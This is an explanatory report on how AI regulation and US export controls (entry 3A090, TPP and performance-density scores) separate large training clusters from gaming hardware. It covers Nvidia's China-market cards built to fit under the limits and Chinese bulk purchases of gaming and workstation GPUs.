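# Separating large AI training clusters from consumer hardware in regulation, and whether the separation can be enforced

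## What separates a training cluster from a gaming computer

Several laws and proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) attach duties to computing power. Some measure it by the speed of a single chip, others by the size of a group of connected chips, the capacity a customer rents, or the total arithmetic used to produce a model. Their drafters mostly target the world's largest installations and say they want to leave gamers, small firms and university laboratories alone. To do that, they need a line between machines that can train the most advanced models and machines built for games, and the line has to keep working after buyers and chipmakers adapt to it.

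Training clusters and gaming computers have a common origin in the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, and researchers began training AI systems on them around 2010 to 2012, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Nvidia, the best-known GPU maker, now sells both gaming cards and chips for data centers.

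### What a training run is

Current AI models consist of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them. Training sets the weights. The computer runs a batch of examples, such as passages of text, through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run repeats these steps, batch after batch, over an enormous body of data. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition.

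A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The total work in a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of the hardware in FLOP/s, or operations per second. People often confuse the two, and *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) recommends using FLOP only for the quantity of operations. A chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second for a week completes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

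That is very little by the standards of frontier models, the most capable of their time. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government when a training run reached 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100, the Nvidia data-center chip used as the field's yardstick, would need about 3,200 years to complete a run of that size at peak speed. Finishing in 100 days would take close to 12,000 H100s, and in practice a good many more, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Heim wrote in 2024 that state-of-the-art models often took tens of thousands of GPUs.

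Training a large model also takes many chips because of the memory it needs. A trillion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, take up two terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 25 of them, and training produces intermediate results that must be stored too. Developers therefore have to split the model across chips. They also split the data, so that different groups of chips work on different batches and then combine their corrections to the weights. Both kinds of splitting require the chips to exchange a lot of data. A set of chips connected so that they can work on one job is called a cluster, and the links between them are its interconnect.

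### One chip against another

US export controls score chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers used. Nvidia's specifications list the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the nominal speed, so the speed without it is about 989 trillion. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800.

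The formula includes bit length so that a chip's score doesn't depend on which number format its maker advertises. The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, reaching 1,979 trillion operations per second without sparsity. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a score of about 15,800, the same as at 16 bits.

The GeForce RTX 5090, the top gaming card of the current generation, is harder to score because Nvidia lists two plain 16-bit speeds for it. The card reaches 419 trillion operations per second when it keeps its running sums in 16 bits, and 209.5 trillion when it keeps them in the more precise 32 bits. Its TPP is about 6,700 at the first speed and half that at the second.

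| | H100 (data center) | RTX 5090 (gaming) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 419 or 209.5 trillion | 2.4 or 4.7 |
| TPP | about 15,800 | about 6,700 or 3,350 | 2.4 or 4.7 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB | 2.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 1.9 |
| Fastest listed link | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 7 |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 575 W | 1.2 |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from its own memory. If it is too low, the chip's arithmetic units sit idle for lack of numbers to multiply. The gaming card has more than half the H100's memory bandwidth.

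The two chips differ most in how fast they can exchange data with other chips. The H100 has NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between neighbouring chips, which runs at 900 gigabytes per second, and a separate network, InfiniBand, connects servers. Nvidia lists only PCI Express for the RTX 5090. This is the ordinary slot on a computer's main board, and its current version carries 128 gigabytes per second. At the quoted rates, the two terabytes of weights in the example above would take about two seconds to cross NVLink, about sixteen seconds to cross PCI Express, and more than four hours to cross a one-gigabit home internet line.

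The table compares an H100 from 2022 with an RTX 5090 from 2025, so it understates the gap between the gaming card and newer data-center chips. According to *AI data centers updates*, a changelog from the research institute Epoch AI, adding 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips raised one site's capacity by the equivalent of 255,000 H100s, or about 2.5 H100s per chip. A B300 is therefore six times as fast as the gaming card, or twelve times with the more precise sums.

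Gaming cards contain AI circuits, and games use them. In its description of the RTX 5090's design, Nvidia explains that the card's Tensor Cores, which do the matrix arithmetic of AI models, run a neural network that sharpens low-resolution frames. Nvidia also predicts that "all gaming will use AI technology for rendering". A rule that covers every chip capable of fast AI arithmetic will therefore cover gaming hardware too.

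### From one card to a million

Analysts compare sites that run different chips by converting their computing power into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI adds up the peak 8-bit speed of all the chips in a building or campus and divides by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. By this method, an RTX 5090 at its faster setting counts as 0.42 of an H100. Export rules instead add up the chips' total processing performance (TPP), which gives the group's aggregate TPP.

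The largest site that Epoch AI knew of in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its estimated capacity was 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, and its computing hardware drew up to 1,246 megawatts. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

University clusters come in all sizes. The one in the table below is an illustration: 32 servers with eight H100s each.

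| Machine | H100-equivalents | Aggregate TPP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming computer, one RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 6,700 | 7,600 years |
| Server with eight H100s | 8 | 127,000 | 400 years |
| University cluster, 256 H100s | 256 | 4.1 million | 12.5 years |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 23 billion | 19 hours |

From top to bottom, computing speed grows about 3.5 million times, with very little of the increase coming from better chips. Company filings cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describe some 440,000 chips at the site by mid-2026, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. At that ratio, the November estimate corresponds to nearly 600,000 chips. Chip quality therefore accounts for a factor of roughly six, and the number of chips for a factor of 600,000. The cluster also depends on its interconnect. One gaming computer in each of 3.5 million homes would match the nominal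 speed of Colossus 2, but ordinary internet lines cannot carry the traffic that conventional training needs.

The last row of the table is the least certain. Epoch AI expects its estimates for record-size sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80% of the time. It also warns that a data center is not the same as a training cluster. Three companies use Colossus 2, and outsiders don't know how much of it ever works on one job. A cluster can also be larger than one site, because developers can network several campuses together, which Epoch AI calls uncommon but already demonstrated below frontier scale. These uncertainties are small compared with a gap of six orders of magnitude.

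The largest clusters are also growing. In August 2024, the largest in Epoch AI's data was a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has since doubled roughly every seven months.

### Why regulate hardware, and why spare most of it

AI models also depend on data, algorithms and skilled people, so it is fair to ask why governments should bother with chips. Sastry and colleagues answer with four properties of computing hardware:

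- It is detectable at scale, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in a big data center with a heavy draw of power.
- It is excludable. A seller can keep a chip from a buyer, whereas anyone who holds a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can pass it on at almost no cost.
- It is quantifiable, so that companies can report how much they have and others can check the report.
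- Few firms make it. A small number of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and a rule that binds them reaches most of the world's supply.

With these properties, they argue, governments could see who is building what, steer computing power towards uses they favour, and enforce prohibitions.

There is decent evidence that large training clusters can be detected. Epoch AI covers 99 data centers using satellite images, permits and public statements, without any legal power to demand information. As of March 2026, it estimated that its dataset covered only 26 percent of global AI computing capacity, although it looks for the largest sites first and doubts that it has missed many of them. The claim that computing power can be quantified is weaker than it sounds. A single official table lists the 16-bit speed of one RTX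 5090 as 209.5, 419 or 838 trillion operations per second, depending on sparsity and the precision of the sums, so a rule has to specify which figure it means. Sastry and colleagues also admit to some bias, since they looked only at deep learning, which uses far more computation than other AI techniques.

The four properties also weaken as the hardware shrinks. A 575-watt card in a bedroom does not show up in satellite images, shops sell it to anyone who can pay, and a register of owners would have to list millions of private people. These are practical reasons to exempt ordinary hardware, but there are also reasons of principle. Sastry and colleagues count threats to personal privacy and the concentration of power among the dangers of governing AI through hardware, and the first safeguard they list is to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing.

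Cost partly separates large training runs from consumer computing even without regulation. Heim points out that the price of a training run rises with its FLOP, so a high enough limit affects only organisations with a great deal of money. In 2024 he assumed a rental price of $1.80 per hour for an H100, which he thought optimistic. At that price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $50 million even if every chip always runs at peak speed, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Startups and academic groups rarely have that much money. But computing gets cheaper every year, and Heim concedes that less wealthy developers may eventually reach a fixed limit.

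The harder objection to the exemption is that some small models may be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues give specialised military AI as an example and accept that rules on large-scale computing will not cover it. The 2023 executive order addressed a similar worry about biology by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

### Four places for a line, and two ways to get it wrong

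Legislators still have to decide what to measure. A limit on chips puts the duty on whoever makes, sells or exports them, before anyone knows what the buyer will do with them. A limit on clusters applies to the hardware an owner has assembled. Where customers rent computing power over the internet, the duty can fall on the provider, who must then identify the customer. A limit on training runs binds the developer, based on the total FLOP used to train a model, regardless of who owned the chips.

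Any regulatory threshold can cover harmless computing or miss dangerous computing. A low limit on chip speed covers a gamer's RTX 5090, while a high one misses thousands of slower chips connected together. That gap is serious because a training cluster differs from a gaming computer almost entirely in how many chips it has and how they are connected. A cluster limit may cover a supercomputer used for weather forecasting and miss a developer whose chips are spread across several buildings. Checks on customers who rent computing power can burden ordinary businesses, and no single provider can see what a customer rents elsewhere. A FLOP limit will cover some large models with no alarming capabilities and miss a small biological model that has them.

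Raising or lowering a limit reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, a regulator needs a better measure, or two measures together. A limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents easily separates the extremes, since it is more than 20,000 times the capacity of the gaming computer, and Colossus 2 has almost 150 times the capacity of the limit. It is harder to separate the clusters between these extremes, which universities, hospitals and mid-sized companies own, and to catch large machines built from parts that each fall under the limit.

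How much an error matters depends on what happens to those above the threshold. Heim wants compute thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny, with other evidence deciding what follows. Under that design, a university that crosses a threshold by accident fills in a form. Under an export ban, it would lose the machine, so the drafters of a ban have to set their threshold much more carefully.

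## Limits on the chip: performance scores and the test of what a chip is marketed for

The United States has limited exports of AI chips by their performance since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, keeps a list of goods that may need a license to be exported or moved between foreign countries. Entry 3A090 covers fast AI chips. BIS has rewritten the entry several times, partly because chipmakers kept releasing products just below its limits. These changes shaped the specifications of several gaming cards.

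### Two scores and a label

The first score is total processing performance (TPP). The technical notes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) base TPP on the highest speed the manufacturer claims, without the doubling for sparsity. The RTX 5090 gaming card therefore scores about 6,700 rather than about 3,350, the other candidate value.

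If a chip's score differs between number formats, the highest score counts. This can make a chip look much more powerful than it does in other comparisons. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives Nvidia's B300 a score of about 54,000, which is 3.4 times the H100's 15,832, whereas Epoch AI counts a B300 as equivalent to 2.5 H100s. The B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic probably explains the gap, since Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits.

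The second score, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Limiting it makes it harder to replace one large chip with several small ones that each stay under the TPP limit. The main density limit is 5.92. At that density, a chip would reach a TPP of 4,800 with 811 square millimetres of silicon, almost exactly the area of the H100's. The limit therefore holds smaller chips to roughly the same performance per square millimetre as a full-sized chip that scores 4,800.

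3A090 combines the two scores with a third test, whether the chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Paragraph .a holds the more powerful chips and paragraph .b a weaker group. (A third paragraph covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits next to the processor in most data-center AI chips.)

| TPP | Performance density | Designed or marketed for data centers | Neither designed nor marketed for them |
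|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a | 3A090.a, but eligible for an exception |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a | outside 3A090 |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b, eligible for an exception | outside 3A090 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b, eligible for an exception | outside 3A090 |
| anything lower | | outside 3A090 | outside 3A090 |

The last column gives the rules for consumer chips, including those used for gaming. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers is outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its performance density. At 4,800 or above, it needs a license unless the exporter can use one of two license exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) or Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). NAC applies to the most restricted destinations, including China. It requires the exporter to notify the Bureau of Industry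 and Security (BIS) before shipping, and BIS can then require a license. ACA applies to less restricted destinations and requires no notice. BIS confirmed in a February 2025 correction that both exceptions cover consumer chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and the weaker data-center chips of paragraph .b, but not the data-center chips of paragraph .a.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 mainly concerns rented computing power. The changes that law firms describe affect destinations, customers and chip factories, but not the cut-offs in the table. Before November, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), advanced chips needed a license for about 40 countries and, anywhere in the world, for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS has now added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those countries.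 It has also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which extended the license requirement for 3A090.a chips worldwide and which BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the license exceptions that disappeared with the AI Diffusion Rule, and NAC and ACA are not among them. Their status in the five added countries is less clear. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that most license exceptions are unavailable there and names only one that remains, for chip manufacturing. An RTX 5090 shipped to a shop in São Paulo may therefore require more paperwork than gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800, which 3A090 still does not cover.

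### What each change answered

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it had both a speed equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and links able to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second to other chips. This was a good way to separate training hardware from gaming hardware, because the two differ most in link speed. Nvidia's top gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, had a TPP above 5,000 but was not covered, because its ordinary PCI Express slot was far too slow to meet the second condition.

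But a manufacturer could also escape the controls by slowing only the links. Nvidia cut the links on its A100 data-center chip, which has a TPP of 4,992, from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. The Bureau of Industry and Security later explained that it had learned of chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" that its controls did not cover.

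The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the rule replaced interconnect speed with performance density as the regulatory parameter and required prior notification for chips in a "gray zone" below the main limit. The A800 now needed a license. The interconnect speed threshold had also kept gaming cards out of the rule. Without it, the fastest gaming cards scored like data-center chips, so their exemption came to depend on how they were marketed.

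Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, shows how closely a designer can fit a chip to a published formula. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, just under the cut-off of 2,400. It has the same area of silicon as the H100, so its performance density is 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the lower TPP cut-off of 1,600 applies. The H20 therefore fell outside both paragraphs. Yet its memory bandwidth, which neither score measures, was 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100's 3,350. Fast memory is especially useful for running a finished model, because the chip must fetch the weights repeatedly as the model produces its answer.

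In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20, and other chips that matched its memory or link speeds, to China. According to press reports, Intel told its Chinese customers that the limits were 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for links, or 1,700 for the two combined. The government imposed these limits by letter to individual companies and did not amend 3A090, so exporters could not find them in the regulations.

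Eight months later, in December 2025, President Trump reversed policy and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials had come to think controlled sales might slow China's drive to build its own chips, and that the newer Blackwell generation remained off limits.

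In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export certain chips to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips that don't meet both conditions still face a presumption of denial. BIS gives two chips as examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100, because the two differ in memory and not in arithmetic. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, within half a percent of the limit, which suggests that officials picked the products first and then a number to fit them. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, is well above the limit.

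A chip under both limits gets a hearing, with conditions attached:

- The model must have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and exports must not delay orders from American customers.
- Total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely.
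- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment and confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity.

Before the laboratory test was introduced, export controls relied on the TPP that the manufacturer published. For these exports, someone other than the manufacturer now measures the hardware. BIS expects about 100 additional license applications a year, which is few enough for laboratory testing, but shops sell gaming cards too quickly for anyone to test them this way.

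### Gaming cards cut to fit the limits

Nvidia advertises its gaming cards in "AI TOPS", trillions of AI operations per second. This figure includes the doubling for sparsity, so the TPP is half the figure multiplied by the bit length. The RTX 4090 has 1,321 AI TOPS at 8 bits, so its TPP is 1,321 ÷ 2 × 8 = 5,284. The RTX 5090 has 3,352 at 4 bits, which gives 6,704, the same score as its faster 16-bit speed gives.

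The cards with a D in their names are versions for the Chinese market.

| Card | AI TOPS | Bit length | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 1,321 | 8 | 5,284 | 8.7 | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 D (2023) | 1,177 | 8 | 4,708 | 7.7 | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 3,352 | 4 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D (2025) | 2,375 | 4 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 1,792 GB/s |
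| RTX 5090 D v2 (2025) | 2,375 | 4 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 1,344 GB/s |

When BIS dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023, the RTX 4090 came under export controls because its score was 10 percent over the limit of 4,800. Nvidia could in principle have kept shipping it to China under the NAC exception by notifying BIS, but it designed a new card instead. The RTX 4090 D has 11 percent fewer processing cores and scores 2 percent below the limit. Chinese gamers also lost some speed in games, because the same cores render graphics.

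Nvidia was more selective in what it cut back on the RTX 5090 D. The card has the same memory and as many general-purpose cores as the RTX 5090, but its AI arithmetic runs 29 percent slower. Games rely mostly on the general-purpose cores, so the change affects them little. A manufacturer can therefore keep down a chip's performance score without making the chip much worse for gaming, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate AI hardware without hurting gamers. This may not last, because Nvidia expects games to rely more and more on AI to draw images.

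The second version of the RTX 5090 D has the same TPP as the first but a quarter less memory and memory bandwidth. The reduction seems intended to meet the limits reported in April 2025, since no published cut-off in 3A090 explains it. The first version's memory bandwidth was 1,792 gigabytes per second, above the reported limit of 1,400, and the second version's is 1,344, just under it. Adding the 128 gigabytes per second of its PCI Express slot brings the total to 1,472, which is also under the combined limit of 1,700.

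All three Chinese versions still have a density above 5.92. Their scores alone would put them in paragraph .a with the data-center chips, and they avoid the license requirement only because Nvidia neither designs nor markets them for data centers. The limit also applies to each card separately, and 3A090 doesn't cap how many cards one buyer may collect. Three or four RTX 4090 Ds match the TPP of an H100, and companies have bought gaming cards in bulk for AI work.

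### Who can say what a chip is for

TPP and density are properties of a chip that anyone can calculate from a datasheet and a laboratory can check. A chip's purpose is harder to establish because it depends on the maker's intentions and advertising. BIS provides detailed technical notes for calculating TPP but no comparable procedure for deciding what a chip is "designed or marketed" for.

A chip's design often doesn't show whether it is meant for consumers or data centers. Nvidia uses the same chip design, AD102, in the RTX 4090 and in the L40S, a card it sells for data centers. The two products differ in cooling, memory, software and price. Sellers also control their own marketing and have an incentive to word it carefully. After the sale, the buyer can put the card in a server rack regardless of how it was marketed.

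These weaknesses matter less because BIS caps the full exemption at a performance score of 4,800, a little under a third of the H100's. Above that, the label only makes a chip eligible for NAC and ACA. The cap limits how much damage a misleading label can do for each chip sold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) faced a related problem with foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry has to know whether a chip falls under 3A090 before shipping it, and foundries have mostly relied on the customer's word. In its January 2025 rule, BIS concluded that customers might misstate what their designs could do and called the risk "not hypothetical". Contracts can forbid a foundry to study the design file, and judging a chip's performance from the file is difficult anyway. Earlier guidance had told foundries to look harder at chips with more than 50 billion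 transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A second company might also package several modest pieces of silicon into one powerful chip.

BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry, or a company that packages and tests chips, must presume that any logic chip from the 16/14-nanometer generation of manufacturing or later belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centers. That takes in most modern processors, including those in phones. The January rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

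- A designer whom BIS trusts can attest to the chip's TPP and density. BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, among them Nvidia, AMD and Apple but also Boeing and the payments company Block. Others could qualify as "authorized" if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no Chinese parent, and agreed to report to BIS through the foundry.
- The foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
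- A packaging company that BIS has approved can make the same attestation about the transistors.

The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the silicon by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 100 million, for example, a chip reaches 30 billion at 300 square millimetres. The estimate may be too high, but if it is under the limit, the true count is too. BIS chose these measures because the companies can verify them. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packager.

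A transistor count is easy to verify, but it can't separate large gaming chips from AI chips. An RTX 5090 has about 92 billion transistors and an H100 about 80 billion, so any limit that clears the gaming card also clears the AI chip. The count can clear small chips, but large gaming chips have to rely on the designer's attestation. High-bandwidth memory is a better sign of an AI chip, since gaming cards use a cheaper kind of memory, and the January rule at least sets a different transistor limit for chips that have it.

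The presumption binds only foundries and packagers, so neither a shop nor its customer has to prove that a graphics card is for games.

In November 2026 BIS began to rely more on trust in the designer. The National Law Review reports that the two attestations about transistors no longer suffice if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the restricted countries or the five new ones. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorized. Holland & Knight add that designers based outside Taiwan and the listed allied countries, notably those in Israel, cannot become "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. An Israeli company with a harmless design may now have to wait for permission that an American rival received in January 2025.

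### Game consoles and other ordinary products

Members of Congress have tried to put limits on chip exports into statute. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. It would give Congress time to review and block licenses for advanced chips going to China and other adversaries, much as it can already block large arms sales. Mast says the bill is not about game consoles.

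Whether a law of this kind covers consumer hardware depends on how it defines a chip. Sony rates its PlayStation 5 Pro at 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,400, half the 4,800 cut-off. But a chip with that TPP exceeds the density limit of 5.92 if its silicon is smaller than 405 square millimetres, and console chips are smaller than that. A statute that used only the 4,800 cut-off would therefore exclude the console, but one that copied all the performance figures of 3A090.a without the test of what a chip is marketed for would cover it.

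Chipmakers complain that performance limits catch ordinary products. In January 2025, Nvidia objected that the AI Diffusion Rule would control technology already common in gaming PCs. The RTX 5070, for example, is a mid-range card that Nvidia launched at $549. By the same arithmetic, its 988 AI TOPS at 4 bits give a TPP of 1,976, and its density is about 7.5. It exceeds both figures in the second row of the first table, so only the test of purpose keeps it out of paragraph .a. BIS conceded that its presumption for foundries could capture a "substantial number of low-risk transactions" and gave that as its reason for offering three ways to overcome it.

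Nvidia had a stronger objection to how gaming cards were classified than to the consequences of that classification. Among gaming cards of the last two generations, only the RTX 4090 and 5090 score above 4,800, and the AI Diffusion Rule included relief for those two. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that the rule also let exporters use the ACA exception for more countries.

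The complaint is likely to grow stronger as gaming cards get faster. The TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card rose 27 percent from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090. The next card down, the RTX 5080, scores about 3,600, and two 27 percent increases would put the card two generations later above the 3A090 threshold of 4,800. BIS can change that threshold but has left it unchanged since 2022. To open the way for the H200, it wrote a new limit of 21,000 for license reviews.

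## Gaming and workstation cards in AI data centers

The limits in 3A090 apply to each card separately, so they do not prevent bulk buying, and by 2026 Chinese AI companies were buying gaming and workstation cards in very large numbers. Most of the evidence comes from news reports that cite unnamed people and often do not separate cards that reached China lawfully from cards that did not.

### A million cards in a year

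In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards within a year. Workstation cards are similar to gaming cards but are sold for engineering, film and design work. The newspaper's sources were industry insiders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. The report describes a shortage of AI chips in China, where factories would make about 3.5 million in 2026 while technology companies wanted well over 5 million. Buyers also still prefer Nvidia's CUDA programming software to Huawei's alternative.

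Most of the cards were RTX Pro 6000Ds, RTX Pro 5000s and RTX 5090s. Tom's Hardware calls them compliant with US export controls, which is wrong for the RTX 5090. That card has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 6,700, above the cut-off of 4,800, so an exporter could lawfully send it to China only with a license or by giving notice under the NAC exception. The two workstation cards are below the cut-off. NVIDIA (2026) rates the Pro 5000 at 2,064 AI TOPS, which gives a TPP of about 4,130. The 6000D, made for China, is a reduced version of the RTX Pro 6000. NVIDIA rates the full RTX Pro 6000 at 4,000 AI TOPS, which gives a TPP of 8,000, far over the cut-off.

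Without a breakdown by model, there is no way to know what share of the million was lawful. The total computing power depends less on the breakdown. A million Pro 5000s would equal about 260,000 H100s by TPP, and a million RTX 5090s would equal about 420,000. Even the higher figure is less than a third of Colossus 2's capacity.

Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* describes footage of technicians moving the processor and memory of new RTX 5090 gaming cards onto slimmer boards made for servers. The article notes that the RTX 5090 is not officially available in China. It also includes a guess that workshops convert thousands of cards a day, which the video can't establish. Two thousand a day would come to 730,000 a year, most of the million cards reported by the Financial Times, so the guess looks high unless the RTX 5090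 made up most of the purchases.

A refitted card may be lawful. *Nvidia reportedly halts RTX 5090D deliveries in China* (Morales, May 2025) reported that Chinese manufacturers were building AI training systems from the RTX 5090 D, the version Nvidia had cut down to fit the export limits. A server version of that card had also leaked.

### The RTX Pro 5500

The largest reported orders are for the RTX Pro 5500, which hardly anyone in China has received yet. Nvidia put the card on its website in September 2026, apparently without a press release. *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026) lists 84 gigabytes of memory, a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second and the same number of general-purpose cores as the RTX 5090. The bandwidth is just below the limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second that the US government reportedly set by letter in April 2025.

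In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of these cards at about $11,400 each, and that orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million (*ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, carried in The Indian Express). By early December The Information had put the total at more than 10 million, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*. Both reports rely on unnamed people, but the Reuters story also cites a public announcement. Tansun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, said on 13 October that it had agreed to buy 20,000 of the cards from a seller it did not name.

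Orders are a poor guide to deliveries, because customers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need. Reports of supply also conflict. According to Reuters, Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards in 2027 and told partners they might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested. With 6 million on order, that is 300,000 to 600,000 cards. Stockton, in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, relays a similar estimate from Bloomberg's unnamed sources of tens of thousands in the next few months and 700,000 by the end of 2027. The Information, however, reports that Nvidia plans to make 6 million over one to two years. Nvidia may have raised its plans since November, or may expect to make most of the cards in 2028. Until someone confirms the larger figure, a few hundred thousand cards by the end of 2027 is the safer estimate.

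The card is exempt from export controls because it is labeled a workstation card. If Nvidia designed or marketed it for data centers, it would have to score below 2,400 to stay outside 3A090, and it almost certainly scores well above that. The label is weak, since Nvidia's own product page, as Lilly quotes it, mentions "rack-mounted deployments". Digital Trends' *Nvidia's new 84GB GPU can split itself in two for AI-heavy workplaces* points to the liquid-cooled version as a further sign that the card belongs in a rack rather than a PC. The Information adds that Nvidia was developing a server rack for 256 of the cards but has put the project on hold until the US and Chinese governments give more guidance. If Nvidia sold such a rack, it could hardly argue that the card was not meant for data centers.

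### What the cards add up to

The Pro 5500's published specifications don't list its AI speed, so outsiders have to estimate its TPP. It must be below 4,800 if Nvidia can ship the card to China without a license or notice. It is probably above the Pro 5000's 4,130, since the Pro 5000 is cheaper and has a third fewer cores. One Pro 5500 is therefore equivalent to between 0.26 and 0.30 of an H100, and 6 million of them to between 1.6 and 1.8 million H100s. The table uses the upper value.

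| Quantity of RTX Pro 5500 cards | Cards | H100-equivalents, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders by December 2026 | over 10 million | 3.0 million |
| Reported production plan, one to two years | 6 million | 1.8 million |
| Reported maximum production in 2027 | 3 million | 910,000 |
| Expected deliveries by the end of 2027 | 700,000 | 210,000 |
| Tansun's announced purchase | 20,000 | 6,000 |

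Measured by TPP, 6 million cards would exceed the 1,475,000 H100-equivalents of Colossus 2. They would also draw up to 3,600 megawatts, nearly three times as much as that site's computing hardware. But TPP measures only arithmetic, and a group of these cards would train a large model much more slowly than Colossus 2.

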